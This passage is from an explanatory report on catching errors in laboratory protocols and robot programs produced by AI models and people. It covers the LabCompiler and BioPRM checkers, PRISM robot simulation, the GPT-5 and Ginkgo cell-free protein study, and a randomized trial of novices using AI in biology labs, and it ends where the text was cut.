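Protocols written by people also have many gaps. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. None of the experiments was described fully enough for the team to write a protocol without asking the original researchers. The papers left out details such as how densely the cells were growing, which reagent product was used or how many cells to inject. For 32% of the experiments, the original researchers did not reply or were not at all helpful.

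The new protocols went through peer review before any work began, but 67% needed changes once the experiments were under way, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. They completed 50 experiments. These figures show that careful experts often can't write a protocol that works unchanged, but they are not error rates, because cells can behave unexpectedly even when a protocol is sound. *Shortcut citations in the methods section* cites similar gaps in other fields, including an assessment of 300 brain-imaging studies that often lacked key information.

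Such gaps may also explain some of the models' weaknesses. If published methods leave out what the scientists did to make an experiment work, a model trained on them has little chance to learn it. Singhal likewise argues that models need to learn from real experiments and their "messy outcomes" as well as from clean published results.

For cloning, the closest human comparison is an audit of finished plasmids. VectorBuilder's *High Prevalence of Errors Found in Lab-Made Plasmids Globally* (2024) reports design or sequence errors in nearly half of the more than 2,500 plasmids that laboratories had sent the company. VectorBuilder sells plasmid design, so it benefits from such a finding, and its customers' plasmids may not be typical. Hiroyuki Nakai, quoted in a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, says the audit points to "a lack of knowledge" about proper quality control.

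Comparing this result with GPT-6 Astra's 27.0% does not show that people are better at cloning. The audit examined finished plasmids, which the laboratories may already have tested and rebuilt. Astra's protocols were first attempts at complicated constructions, with no chance to learn from a failed experiment.

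## Finding errors in a protocol before it is run

The cloning protocols that failed in the simulator mostly read well. Many experiments have no simulator, but a laboratory can still check the text of a protocol. Two studies from October 2026 tested how well AI does this. One is the source of the protocol with 16 samples in one step and 24 in another, and describes LabCompiler, which tries to repair errors. The other describes BioPRM, which only detects them. BioPRM's tests included sound protocols, so they also measure how often a checker raises a false alarm.

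### How LabCompiler repairs a protocol

LabCompiler checks a protocol before it prepares any work for robots or people. Li and colleagues built this check as a loop of diagnosis, repair and verification. An AI model reads the goal of the experiment and the protocol, marks suspicious passages and proposes a new version with as few changes as possible. The verification stage compares the new version with the original to check that the repair removes the fault, the steps are consistent and nothing that was correct has changed. If the new version fails, the model receives both versions and the reasons for the failure, and tries again. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, LabCompiler marks the protocol as unresolved and keeps it out of automated work.

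Some checks follow fixed rules that the model can't override, and others depend on the model's scientific judgment. A "verified" protocol has passed these checks, but Li and colleagues point out that this does not prove it scientifically correct. LabCompiler records the evidence for each change so that a scientist can review them individually.

### Naming an error and repairing it

To test the system, Li and colleagues made 2,000 faulty protocols by inserting one error into each, with 500 errors of each kind.

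| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C |
| Missing step | Nothing stops the labelling reaction before the cells are washed |
| Mismatch between steps | Two distant steps assume different numbers of samples |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 µl of a named salt solution |

Vague instructions are not subtle flaws, but the other three kinds of error can be.

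Each system had to name the kind of error and repair the protocol, without knowing where the error was. Accuracy is the share of errors whose kind the system named correctly. Two AI models scored each repair 2 if it fully solved the problem, 1 if it was partly right and 0 if it failed or did damage. Li and colleagues converted the average to a repair score from 0 to 100. Experts rescored 30% of the answers, and their averages were within two points of the AI models' averages.

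| Kind of error (accuracy % / repair score) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LabCompiler | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4 / 61.2 | 72.6 / 52.6 | 78.8 / 54.0 | 85.6 / 63.9 |
| Missing step | 78.4 / 38.9 | 79.6 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 39.1 | 93.8 / 44.4 |
| Mismatch between steps | 54.4 / 56.2 | 48.4 / 55.3 | 59.2 / 64.0 | 66.8 / 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4 / 25.3 | 48.2 / 26.8 | 49.6 / 30.6 | 64.2 / 35.3 |
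| Average | 64.9 / 45.4 | 62.2 / 43.4 | 66.9 / 46.9 | 77.6 / 54.0 |

Models were generally better at naming the kind of error than at repairing it, especially when a step was missing. A model can identify that a step to stop the reaction is missing before the cells are washed, but a repair must also give the right reagent, amount and time. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because a random guess names the right kind of error a quarter of the time, while a partly correct repair gets half the points.

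Mismatches were the exception because the correct number is usually elsewhere in the protocol, so a model can restore it even if it misclassifies the error as a wrong value.

The low repair scores for vague instructions may be partly unfair. When the figure of 500 µl is removed, the rest of the protocol may not contain enough information to recover it. A careful model would ask the scientist, but under the scoring rules it gets no credit for an error it leaves unresolved.

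LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which on its own averaged 50.8% for accuracy and 35.9 for repair. The added checks therefore brought a weaker model slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged about 46.8 for repair, almost the same as LabCompiler's 46.9.

Repeated rounds of checking helped most where the protocol contained the evidence for a correction. On a sample of 400 protocols, repeated checking scored 10.4 points higher than a single attempt for mismatches, but only 1.7 points higher for missing steps. Another round can expose a contradiction, but it doesn't necessarily supply knowledge the model lacks.

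The version with memory had practised on 400 other faulty protocols, comparing its repairs with the correct versions and storing general advice. This raised its average accuracy by 10.7 points and its repair score by 7.1. Li and colleagues used the same rules to create the practice and test errors, so part of the gain could come from learning those rules.

### Real errors from student teams

Li and colleagues therefore also tested LabCompiler on 259 protocols with real errors. These came from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer biological systems. Experts found the errors and wrote the corrections, and none of these protocols went into LabCompiler's memory.

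| System | Accuracy (%) | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler | 54.4 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 76.8 | 55.5 |

With memory, LabCompiler did about as well on the real errors as on the inserted ones, which is good evidence that its advice carries over to real errors. However, the experts kept only protocols with one clear main error that belonged to one of the four kinds and had a correction they could defend. Any errors the experts overlooked are missing from the collection, and those may be the subtlest. Students' mistakes may also differ from those of experienced scientists or AI models.

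All the protocols in both tests contained an error, so the results can't show how often LabCompiler would "repair" a sound one.

### How BioPRM judges a step in context

In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small model based on Llama 3.1 8B to judge each step of a protocol. This kind of model is called a process reward model because it scores the steps of a piece of work as well as or instead of the final result.

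Whether a step is right can depend on the rest of the protocol. For example, washing cells is a sound instruction unless an earlier step discarded them. But a language model of this type processes text from left to right, so its internal state after step 3 contains information about only the task and steps 1 to 3. BioPRM combines this state with the one at the end of the protocol, which reflects all the steps, and calculates the probability that step 3 is wrong. It also gives a type of error and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

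In the first of two training stages, the model learned from 22,423 protocols with a label for each step. About half of the protocols were sound. AI models helped create the flawed versions by altering sound protocols, and helped label them.

The second stage added pairs of protocols that differ in one detail of one step. In one pair, about analysing DNA sequences, the sound version compares the sequencing data with a draft genome, while the flawed version compares the draft with itself. Let *s*₋ be the model's error score for that step in the flawed version and *s*₊ its score for the same step in the sound one. Training adjusts the model to make this penalty smaller:

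penalty = ln(1 + e^−(*s*₋ − *s*₊))

If both steps get the same score, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the flawed step scores 3 points higher, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Since everything else in the pair is identical, the model can reduce the penalty only by responding to the altered detail.

Shao and colleagues tested how much context helps by removing information about the whole protocol from the step judgments. This lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, from 76.4% to 73.2%. Adding the stage with pairs raised the score by only about half a point over the first stage alone, which could be chance because they trained each version once.

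BioPRM was weakest on unmet dependencies, where a step needs a material or condition that is not available at that point. It detected and correctly classified only 49% of these errors. They were also rare in training, making up 198 of the 10,586 pairs. Human readers may struggle with them too, because finding one means keeping track of what earlier steps have produced and used up.

### Detection and false alarms

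BioPRM's test set contained 1,304 flawed protocols and 1,345 sound ones. The table gives the verdicts on whole protocols, and its last column shows what share of alarms would be correct if only one protocol in ten were flawed.

| Checker | Flawed protocols found (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Correct alarms if 10% are flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 79.6 | 9.4 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6 | 9.5 | 37 |
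| GLM-5.3-flash | 45.1 | 11.8 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 48.7 | 15.8 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0 | 35.2 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.2 | 42.8 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 50.0 | 14 |

GPT-6 Luna found nearly as many flawed protocols as BioPRM, but wrongly flagged more than four times as many sound ones. Qwen3.8-flash-next wrongly flagged about as many sound protocols as BioPRM, but missed half of the flawed ones.

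The comparison favours BioPRM somewhat. It had trained on errors made in the same way as the test errors, while the general models had to answer with a single digit and no explanation. None of the general models was among the strongest available, such as Claude Opus 5. They also seem to have been tested on fewer protocols. Shao and colleagues describe a common test set of 2,649 protocols, but GPT-6 Luna's percentages match catching 85 of 113 flawed protocols and wrongly flagging 65 of 152 sound ones, which together make up about a tenth of the full set. With so few protocols, Luna's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 51%.

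### When most protocols are sound

About half of the test protocols were flawed, which is probably a far higher share than in a typical laboratory. Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 protocols and 100 of them are flawed. GPT-6 Luna would flag 75 of the flawed protocols and 385 of the 900 sound ones, so only 16% of its 460 flags would be correct. BioPRM would flag 80 flawed protocols and 84 sound ones, so about half of its flags would be correct.

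In general, if *p* is the share of protocols that are flawed, *d* the share of flawed protocols that the checker finds and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If only one protocol in 50 were flawed, the share would fall to 3.5% for GPT-6 Luna and 15% for BioPRM.

A protocol that passes a check is less likely to be flawed, but it is not certain to be sound. If one in ten protocols were flawed at the start, 4.6% of those that GPT-6 Luna passed would still be flawed, compared with 2.4% of those that BioPRM passed.

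A laboratory could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher error score before the checker flags a protocol. Shao and colleagues set BioPRM's threshold on a collection in which nearly half the protocols were flawed, so a higher threshold would probably suit ordinary use better. They also trained a simpler model that judges only the protocol as a whole, and set its threshold to keep false alarms near 5%. This model found 70.7% of the flawed protocols and flagged 5.4% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 protocols were flawed, 59% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 29 flawed protocols, while BioPRM would miss 20.

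The better threshold depends on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms. Before an experiment that uses up a patient's last tissue sample, it is worth rereading five sound protocols to find one flawed one. In routine work, people may soon stop reading the warnings if that many are false.

### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

These calculations assume that a checker finds real errors as often as inserted ones. Inserted errors are convenient because the researchers know where they are, but most of them change a single detail in an otherwise sound text. A scientist who has misunderstood a technique may instead write a protocol whose steps are all wrong but consistent with each other.

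BioPRM's test also used protocols of at most seven steps, so it gives little information about whether BioPRM would catch a mismatch between, say, steps 3 and 30. Biologists reviewed the protocols that Shao and colleagues collected themselves, but not the altered versions from an existing collection, which AI models had helped to label. BioPRM may therefore have partly learned what an AI model considers an error. Some of the supposedly sound protocols may also contain real mistakes, in which case some of the false alarms were justified. Farrag found such mistakes in programs that were labelled as correct but that AI reviewers had rejected.

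According to Sivakumar and colleagues, two earlier tests, BioLP-bench (2024) and TroubleshootingBench (2025), also insert a critical mistake into a protocol, and the task is to identify the step responsible. BioLP-bench includes harmless changes too, so a model can't succeed just by spotting text that looks edited. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives BioLP-bench scores for four open models, from 12.5% for Qwen3-Coder to 25.0% for gpt-oss-120b. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 37.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, as reported by its developer, xAI. The human experts who took the test, mostly graduate students, scored about 38%. These models are no longer the strongest, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

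OpenAI still uses TroubleshootingBench, which it describes as a test of "real-world errors in expert-written lab protocols" that depend on unwritten knowledge. If the errors come from real laboratory work, the test avoids part of the problem with artificial errors.

Scores are much higher when a model can choose from a list of answers. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols, Li and colleagues report 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 86% for LabCompiler and 79% for human experts. The humans left more questions unanswered, but they were right on 87% of those they answered, slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

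### Errors that endanger the person at the bench

A protocol can give the right result and still injure whoever follows it. Suppose one step is to heat a bottle of agar, a gel on which bacteria grow, but the protocol leaves out loosening the cap first. Pressure can build up until the bottle bursts. If it doesn't burst, the agar will be fine, so no experimental control would reveal the omission.

LabSafety Bench tests whether AI models can identify hazards like this and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. None of the 19 models in the published results scored above 70% at identifying hazards. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier.

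*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out a less prominent result. Giving the models relevant reference material often made their safety answers worse. This is surprising because a library of protocols had helped models write more complete protocols in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Reference material might distract a model from the hazard, so adding a laboratory safety manual won't necessarily make its answers safer.

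Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions, includes 21 questions on safety and gives each model two scores on them. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models, with 42.9% and 50.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%, although it scored about 86% on questions about experiment notes. With so few safety questions, small differences between models mean little.

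### What human reviewers look for

An expert reader compares a protocol with how they would do the experiment themselves, which is a good way to find an implausible temperature, a missing control or a reagent that doesn't suit the cells. But experts also fill gaps without noticing. Someone who always loosens the cap may not see that the protocol omits this step, while a beginner following the text would leave the cap tight. Experts also can't foresee everything that happens at the bench, as the cancer replication project showed.

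A written risk assessment lists an experiment's hazardous materials, equipment and steps, who could be hurt and how badly, and precautions such as gloves, a fume hood or a loosened cap. It is not designed to check whether the experiment will work. An error in the protocol can also make the assessment wrong. For example, if the protocol understates the concentration of an acid, the assessor may choose precautions for a more dilute acid.

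A biosafety committee examines work with organisms, biological materials or altered genes that could harm people or the environment. It considers what the organism can do, how the laboratory will contain it, whether the staff have the right training and how they will dispose of the waste. The committee usually approves a project and its main procedures, not every later change to a volume or waiting time. Other safety staff often handle chemical and physical dangers, such as a sealed bottle on a hotplate. The committee's approval is therefore no evidence that a pair of primers will work or that the experiment has the control it needs.

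The protocol with enough reagent for 16 samples but instructions for 24 could pass all three reviews. An expert can easily miss the mismatch, and it creates no hazard for the other two reviews to address. Writing the number of samples beside each step would expose the error in a few minutes.

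## Experiments run by robots: simulation before, measurement after

A lab assistant can see that the reagent for 16 samples has run out. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot common in university laboratories, has no liquid sensor, as Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues explain in *AEGIS* (2026). The robot would draw up air, dispense it into the last eight tubes and report no error.

Somebody also has to turn the protocol into a program before a robot can carry it out, so an error can lie in the biology, in the translation or in the code. Li and colleagues explain this part of LabCompiler with a harmless instruction, to add 100 µl of blue dye to every occupied well of a plate. The plate has 17 occupied wells, so the software expands the instruction into 17 transfers. For an OT-2, the program might look like this:

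```python
for well in occupied:
    pipette.transfer(100, dye, well)
```

If the protocol calls for 100 µl when it should call for 10 µl, the error is in the biology, and the program adds ten times too much. If the programmer takes "occupied" to mean the first 17 wells but the samples are in every other column, the error is in the translation, and some samples get no dye while some empty wells do. An error in the code can be as small as writing `occupied[1:]`, which skips the first well. In each case the robot receives valid commands and carries them out.

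### What simulation exposed in six robot programs

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory built a system that tests such programs on virtual robots first. In *PRISM* (2026), Hsu, Setty and colleagues asked six AI models to turn a written protocol into robot commands. The protocol was for PCR, which copies a stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. A robot arm carries a plate of samples from the OT-2 to a sealer, then to a thermocycler for the heating and cooling. The arm then takes the plate to a peeler, which removes the seal, and to a plate reader, which measures how brightly each well glows.

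Of the six first programs, only GPT-5's included the commands to open both the thermocycler and the plate reader before the arm inserted the plate. In a real laboratory, the other five would have made the arm push the plate against a closed machine.

PRISM runs each program in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory. The laboratory's normal control software sends its usual commands to simulated robots. The simulation stops if objects collide unexpectedly, if the arm tries to pick up a plate that isn't there, or if a position is out of reach. The model then receives an error message in plain English and revises its program.

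| Model | F1 score of first program | Simulation runs needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 3, but a step was still missing |

The F1 score accounts for missing and extra steps. The number of runs includes the first, so Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed only one revision. After an error message about one closed machine, these two models corrected the commands for both machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the machine in the message and hit the same error at the other. The models all date from 2025, and the comparison uses one initial program from each, so the ranking matters less than the omission that five of them shared.

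In a single trial, self-review worked less well than simulation. Hsu and colleagues switched off the simulation and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder plan, in which two plates would end up in the plate reader at once. When they asked the model to look for mistakes, it found the conflict but moved one plate to a spot that the robots needed for the other. It corrected that on a second review and declared the program ready, but the program still put plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way.

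### Errors outside the simulation

The third program from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed PRISM's simulation, but it did not remove the plate's seal before the plate reader measured the samples. A researcher noticed this and told the model, which added the step in its fourth version. PRISM had accepted the sealed plate because it simulates robots and plates, but not liquids, chemical reactions or living cells.

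A wrong temperature would pass the simulation for the same reason. PCR normally heats DNA to about 95 °C to separate its two strands. If someone swaps the digits and enters 59 °C, the simulation still runs to the end, because the thermocycler can heat the plate to that temperature too. In the real machine, the strands would stay together and the reaction would copy no DNA.

An easy pass can therefore mean that the simulation doesn't cover the difficult part. Hsu and colleagues also tested a protocol for Cell Painting, which stains parts of cells with several dyes for the microscope. All six models passed on the first attempt. But the simulation doesn't model adding and washing off liquids in the right order, which is most of the difficulty. The experiment also needed less coordination between robots. An expert reviewed the steps, but nobody ran them in a laboratory.

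Setty and colleagues looked for errors that the robot maker's simulator accepts. In one example, a pipette tip touches a sample that contains DNA and then the negative control, a well that should contain none. The movements are all valid, but the stray DNA can make the control glow. The researchers collected 11 supposedly correct programs, mostly from Opentrons' official tutorials and protocol library, and found that two reused tips in a way that could cause contamination.

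Their checker, AEGIS, combines a language model with 22 written rules, such as changing tips between a DNA sample and the negative control. On 24 programs it reached an F1 score of 0.97, after the researchers relabelled the two faulty tutorials. Each inserted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the score doesn't measure how well AEGIS would find errors that no rule covers.

AEGIS also monitors the pipette through a camera during the run, because a correct program can still fail if a tip is missing or a bubble gets in. In a small demonstration, it detected a missing tip in all five trials. With its default settings, it detected wells that received too little liquid in three of five trials for each colour of dye, but in none of the trials with water. More expensive robots, costing $100,000 to $300,000, can detect many such failures by measuring pressure in the pipette.

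### How much of LabCompiler's code was executable

After repairing a written protocol, LabCompiler groups related actions, such as adding a liquid and mixing it, into units. It assigns each unit to one of 45 types of device or to a person, then writes code for the automated units. It checks the code against the device's limits and tests it in a simulator if one exists.

| Measure | LabCompiler | Best model working alone | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone |
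|---|---|---|---|
| Units assigned to the right machine or person (%) | 74.7 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
| Automated units with executable code (%) | 63.3 | 50.4 | 29.4 |
| Code-fidelity score (0 to 100) | 53.8 | 46.4 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best single model at assigning the work, and Claude Opus 5 was the best on the other two measures. LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Li and colleagues report LabCompiler's gains over that model, so the model's own results can be calculated by subtraction.

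More than a third of the automated units therefore had no usable code. The code-fidelity score measures whether executable code still carries out the intended experiment. Two AI judges rated the actions, the experimental conditions and the logic from 0 to 5, and a score of 53.8 corresponds to an average rating of about 2.7. Most of the loss seems to occur in the translation for a particular machine, since LabCompiler's general description of the experiment scored about 95 on similar criteria before that step.

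*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports a much higher figure for another agent, which produced a successful protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time in three simulated laboratories. Li and colleagues caution that their measures don't cover wet-lab outcomes either, so neither result shows how many experiments would have worked. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such agents by whether they preserve the biological intent throughout an experiment, not only by how plausible the protocol reads.

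### Pilot runs, controls and replicates

The methods laboratories have long used to check whether a procedure worked also test its instructions. One is a pilot run, which tries the procedure on a small scale or with cheap materials. For example, before using real samples, a scientist could have the robot dispense dye into an empty plate and see at a glance whether it reached the right wells. Hsu and colleagues similarly had PRISM fill plates with coloured patterns, including a diagonal and a checkerboard.

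A positive control should give a signal, so if it doesn't, some part of the procedure has failed. A negative control should give no signal, and one that does suggests contamination. Replicates are several copies of the same sample, and large differences between them suggest uneven pipetting or another source of random variation.

| Error in a PCR run | Check that would probably expose it |
|---|---|
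| The arm inserts a plate into a closed machine | Simulation of the robots |
| The robot fills the wrong wells | Pilot run with dye |
| The program heats the DNA to 59 °C instead of 95 °C | Positive control |
| A tip carries DNA into a well that should have none | Negative control |
| The pipette delivers uneven volumes | Replicates |
| Somebody swaps two patients' samples | None of these |

Replicates do little to reveal a wrong instruction, because every replicate receives the same wrong treatment. If a protocol puts ten times too much dye in four replicate wells, their readings can still agree with each other.

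When Hsu and colleagues ran one of PRISM's PCR programs on real robots, the test wells glowed strongly and the control wells stayed at the background level. The readings were consistent with those a scientist got by hand. The run tested the temperatures, the liquids and the seal, which the simulation could not check.

People still have to interpret such measurements correctly. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose robots make new materials. A 2023 paper reported that the lab had made dozens of them within days. The journal corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

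### 36,000 protein mixtures at Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a much larger scale with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories. The model searched for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much each mixture has made. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures and that the protein's cost fell by 40%.

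GPT-5 did not program the robots. According to Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Ginkgo's staff wrote those programs, and GPT-5 supplied a list of mixtures for each plate in a fixed format. Software then checked several things:

- the layout of the plate, including the controls and the wells with known amounts of protein
- the number of copies of each mixture
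- whether each reagent was available and its volume was allowed

Only designs that passed the checks could go to the robots. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some failed. OpenAI says the checks prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in writing but can't be carried out by the robots.

Two flawed designs still got through among the 480 plates in the six main rounds. In one, GPT-5 tried to reduce a fixed amount of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the mixtures exceeded the permitted 20 µl. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what is probably the same error, in which GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water and the technicians ran the plate anyway. Smith and colleagues then added a rule to the software to prevent a repeat.

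The other flaw was that GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Each well on the plate received only the sugars glucose and ribose, and made no protein.

A plate without protein is easy to notice. If its positive controls still glow, the fault is probably in the design rather than the robots. The overfilled plate is closer to a subtle flaw, because slightly diluted mixtures could still produce believable results.

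Smith and colleagues take the two plates as evidence that such errors are rare, affecting less than 1% of the designs the robots carried out. That count excludes designs the software rejected. It could also miss errors that only made a mixture worse, because in a search through thousands of recipes, such a mixture looks like any other bad recipe.

### What the repeats revealed

Each plate held four copies of 78 mixtures, positive and negative controls, and wells with known amounts of the protein. The robots measured each plate before the mixtures started to react, to confirm that the known amounts were there and that the cell contents had gone in.

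In the first round, the copies often gave different results. On some plates, their standard deviation was more than 40% of the average, which GPT-5 criticised in its notes on the data. Ginkgo's staff diluted some reagents so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that tended to form solids. The typical standard deviation then fell to 17% of the average. Checking the written designs could not have revealed this problem, because the designs were fine.

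Review by another AI model was less useful. In the first three rounds, a model told to act as the head of a laboratory scored the designs, but some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores. In the next two rounds, the team chose at random among the designs that had passed the software's checks, and results still improved.

### How solid the 40% saving is

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Smith and colleagues calculated the older figure from the cost and yield in Jewett's paper rather than by running his recipe alongside their own, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the saving. All the researchers work or have worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which paid for the study.

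The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. The mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in those tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. A recipe that does well in one kind of container may do poorly in another, so the team was right to retest its best mixtures.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, points out that the largest improvement came when several things changed at once. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and Jewett's paper, while Ginkgo's staff switched to better DNA and cell contents. Running some of the old mixtures with the new materials would have helped separate these effects. Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own, although GPT-5 had suggested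 one of his main savings before it had access to his paper.

The recipe may not work equally well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 of them, a standard laboratory test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### A cloning protocol that people carried out

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an earlier study, with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, in which people did the laboratory work. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning method, which joins two pieces of DNA and puts the result into harmless laboratory bacteria. Scientists tried the proposals and counted the colonies that grew. They gave GPT-5 no guidance apart from clarifying questions.

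GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of the joining step over five rounds, and 13 versions of the step that puts the DNA into bacteria. The scientists first tested each version once. OpenAI doesn't say how many did worse than the original method, and its chart of the five rounds shows only the best result so far. The scientists also postponed proposals that needed reagents they didn't have, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the published results.

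Picking the best of many single measurements favours lucky ones. Suppose all 44 versions were no better than the original, and random variation gave each measurement a standard deviation of 30%. The highest of 44 such results lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so the apparent winner would look about 66% better. If the scientists repeated the measurement on that version, the advantage would on average disappear.

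Some of this seems to have happened. When the scientists retested the eight best joining reactions, many showed smaller gains than before. Of the reactions that held up, the strongest came from the fifth round and added two proteins that help matching DNA ends pair up.

The scientists then repeated the main comparisons in three independent experiments and sequenced the DNA to confirm that the colonies contained the right product. The new joining step gave 2.6 times as many correct colonies as the original, the change to the other step gave 36 times as many, and the two together gave 79 times as many. The new joining step also used different temperatures, which might have explained its gain. To rule this out, the scientists ran the reaction without one of the added proteins and then without both, and it did worse each time.

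That is good evidence for the gain in this set-up. OpenAI does not expect the new joining step to replace the simpler standard method for most purposes.

A robot later ran the original method and an improved version from the first round. The improved version gave 2.13 times as many colonies as the original, close to the 2.39 times that people had achieved. But for both methods, the robot's colony counts were about ten times lower than people's. A fault that lowers the results of an experiment and its control by the same factor doesn't change their ratio, so only the raw counts showed that the robot was doing something worse.

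## A trial of 153 beginners in a biology laboratory

Unlike the scientists who tried GPT-5's cloning proposals, many people who ask an AI model for help don't know enough to judge the results. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested how much AI models help beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that beginners with AI completed the main tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet, and wrong instructions were part of the reason.

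### Two groups and five tasks

The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, and a statistician then divided them at random into two groups. The first group, with 76 people, could search the web, read forums and watch videos. The second, with 77, could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

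The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive, cloning two plasmids, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production).

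Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Each sample carried a code, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

### Results and statistical power

Most of the success rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial.

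| Task | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture | 55 | 69 |
| Cloning | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. Different results for one or two participants could have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI access either greatly lowering or greatly raising the completion rate.

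Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence against the very large benefit that many experts expected, but not against a moderate one. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 forecasters and experts, whose median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 27%. The virologists' median was 40%.

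The AI group's results were most encouraging in cell culture. Its success rate was almost 14 percentage points higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, and this difference was statistically significant. But excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

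The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate and final steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that pools all five tasks estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

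### Wrong fragments in the cloning task

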